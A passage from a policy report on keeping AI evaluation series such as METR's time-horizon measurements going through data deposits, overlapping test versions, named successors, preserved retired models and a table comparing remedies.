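A useful deposit contains more than the final scores. Anyone continuing METR's series would also need the times humans took on the tasks, the agents' runs, the scaffold and the rule for handling suspicious runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that rule. METR staff have contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should report about their evaluations so that readers can judge their rigour. STREAM covers only chemical and biological weapons so far, but maintainers could write the same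 kind of record for a time horizon or a capability index.

The tasks are harder to share, because developers could train on any that METR published. Giving them to a second organisation would double the number of places they could leak from. METR could instead deposit an encrypted copy and give the key to a lawyer or another trusted party, with instructions to pass the key to a successor if METR closed. Academic publishers have a similar arrangement with CLOCKSS, an archive that keeps copies of journals and opens them to everyone if they disappear from the market.

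None of this produces the next value or corrects the old ones.

### Overlap between versions

When a maintainer changes its tests, it should run some models on both the old and the new version. In 2004, the people who run the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running American school test, gave the old version of their long-term test to some randomly chosen pupils and a revised version to others. This let them separate the effect of the new test from any change in what pupils knew.

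The number of models matters. Suppose the ratio between a model's new time horizon and its old one typically varies by a factor of 1.5 from model to model. If the maintainer links the versions through k models, and the variations are independent, the link is uncertain by a factor of about:

1.5^(1/√k)

The factor is 1.5 with one model, 1.22 with four and 1.14 with nine. A handful of well-chosen models therefore provides most of the possible reduction. They should range from weak to strong, because the ratio may change with ability.

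Every run on an old model uses staff time and money that could go to a new one, so a maintainer under pressure will be tempted to skip the overlap. It should keep the overlap, even if that delays a new model's score by a few weeks, because it can't link the versions once the old models are gone.

### Successors and retired models

A maintainer can also agree in advance on who would take over. Under American tax law, the assets of a charity that closes must go to another charitable or public purpose, so METR's and Epoch's data could not simply end up with a developer's shareholders. But the law doesn't ensure that the recipient knows how to use them. Epoch could name a university to take over its database, and METR could name AISI to take over its tasks. The agreement should cover the website, the private tasks and a reserve large enough to pay the old staff for a few months while they teach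 the new ones.

A succession plan is weakest where access depends on confidential agreements. A developer that gave METR access to its internal records did not agree to give METR's successor the same access, so the successor would have to negotiate again. A named successor may also have lost interest or money by the time it is needed, so the two organisations should renew their succession agreement every year or two.

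Developers can keep retired models available for research. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It has also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers since retiring it, and to programmers on request. xAI went further by letting anyone download the weights of two old models, Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, so copies could survive even if xAI closed.

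Publishing the weights is the safest option for a series, but it creates a risk for the public because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. That risk was small with Grok-1 but would be serious with the models of late 2026. For the newer models, developers could instead promise evaluators a few weeks of access each year to a short list of retired models, perhaps one or two per developer for each year. The cost would be modest because developers would not have to run the models the rest of the time.

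Such a promise is only as reliable as the company that makes it. An EU or US law requiring developers to give notice and a last chance to test before retiring a model would be more dependable, and much less intrusive than most other rights evaluators want.

The table shows which kind of loss each remedy protects against.

| Remedy | Loss of money | Loss of access | Loss of permission to publish |
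|---|---|---|---|
| Longer grants | Yes, until they end | No | No |
| More donors | Yes, unless they all cut back together | No | No |
| Endowment or ten-year fund | Yes, if costs don't grow too fast | No | No |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Yes | No | No |
| House bill for the US centre | Partly; Congress must still provide the money | No | No, without a duty to publish |
| Fixed publication dates in law | No | No | Yes, apart from any exceptions |
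| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for the Commission's experts | No |
| EU code of practice | Slightly, through free access | Partly; the developer chooses | Partly |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No, but developers must publish their own reports |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Partly, for auditors | Not clear |
| Right of access through a regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | No | Partly, and only while companies cooperate | No |
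| Deposited data, code and tasks | Saves past values and helps a successor | Saves past values | Only for what is already public |
| Overlap between versions | Helps a successor continue the series | No | No |
| Named successor | Yes, if it has money of its own | No | No |
| Preserved models | Lets somebody fill the gap later | Partly, if the developer lets evaluators in | No |
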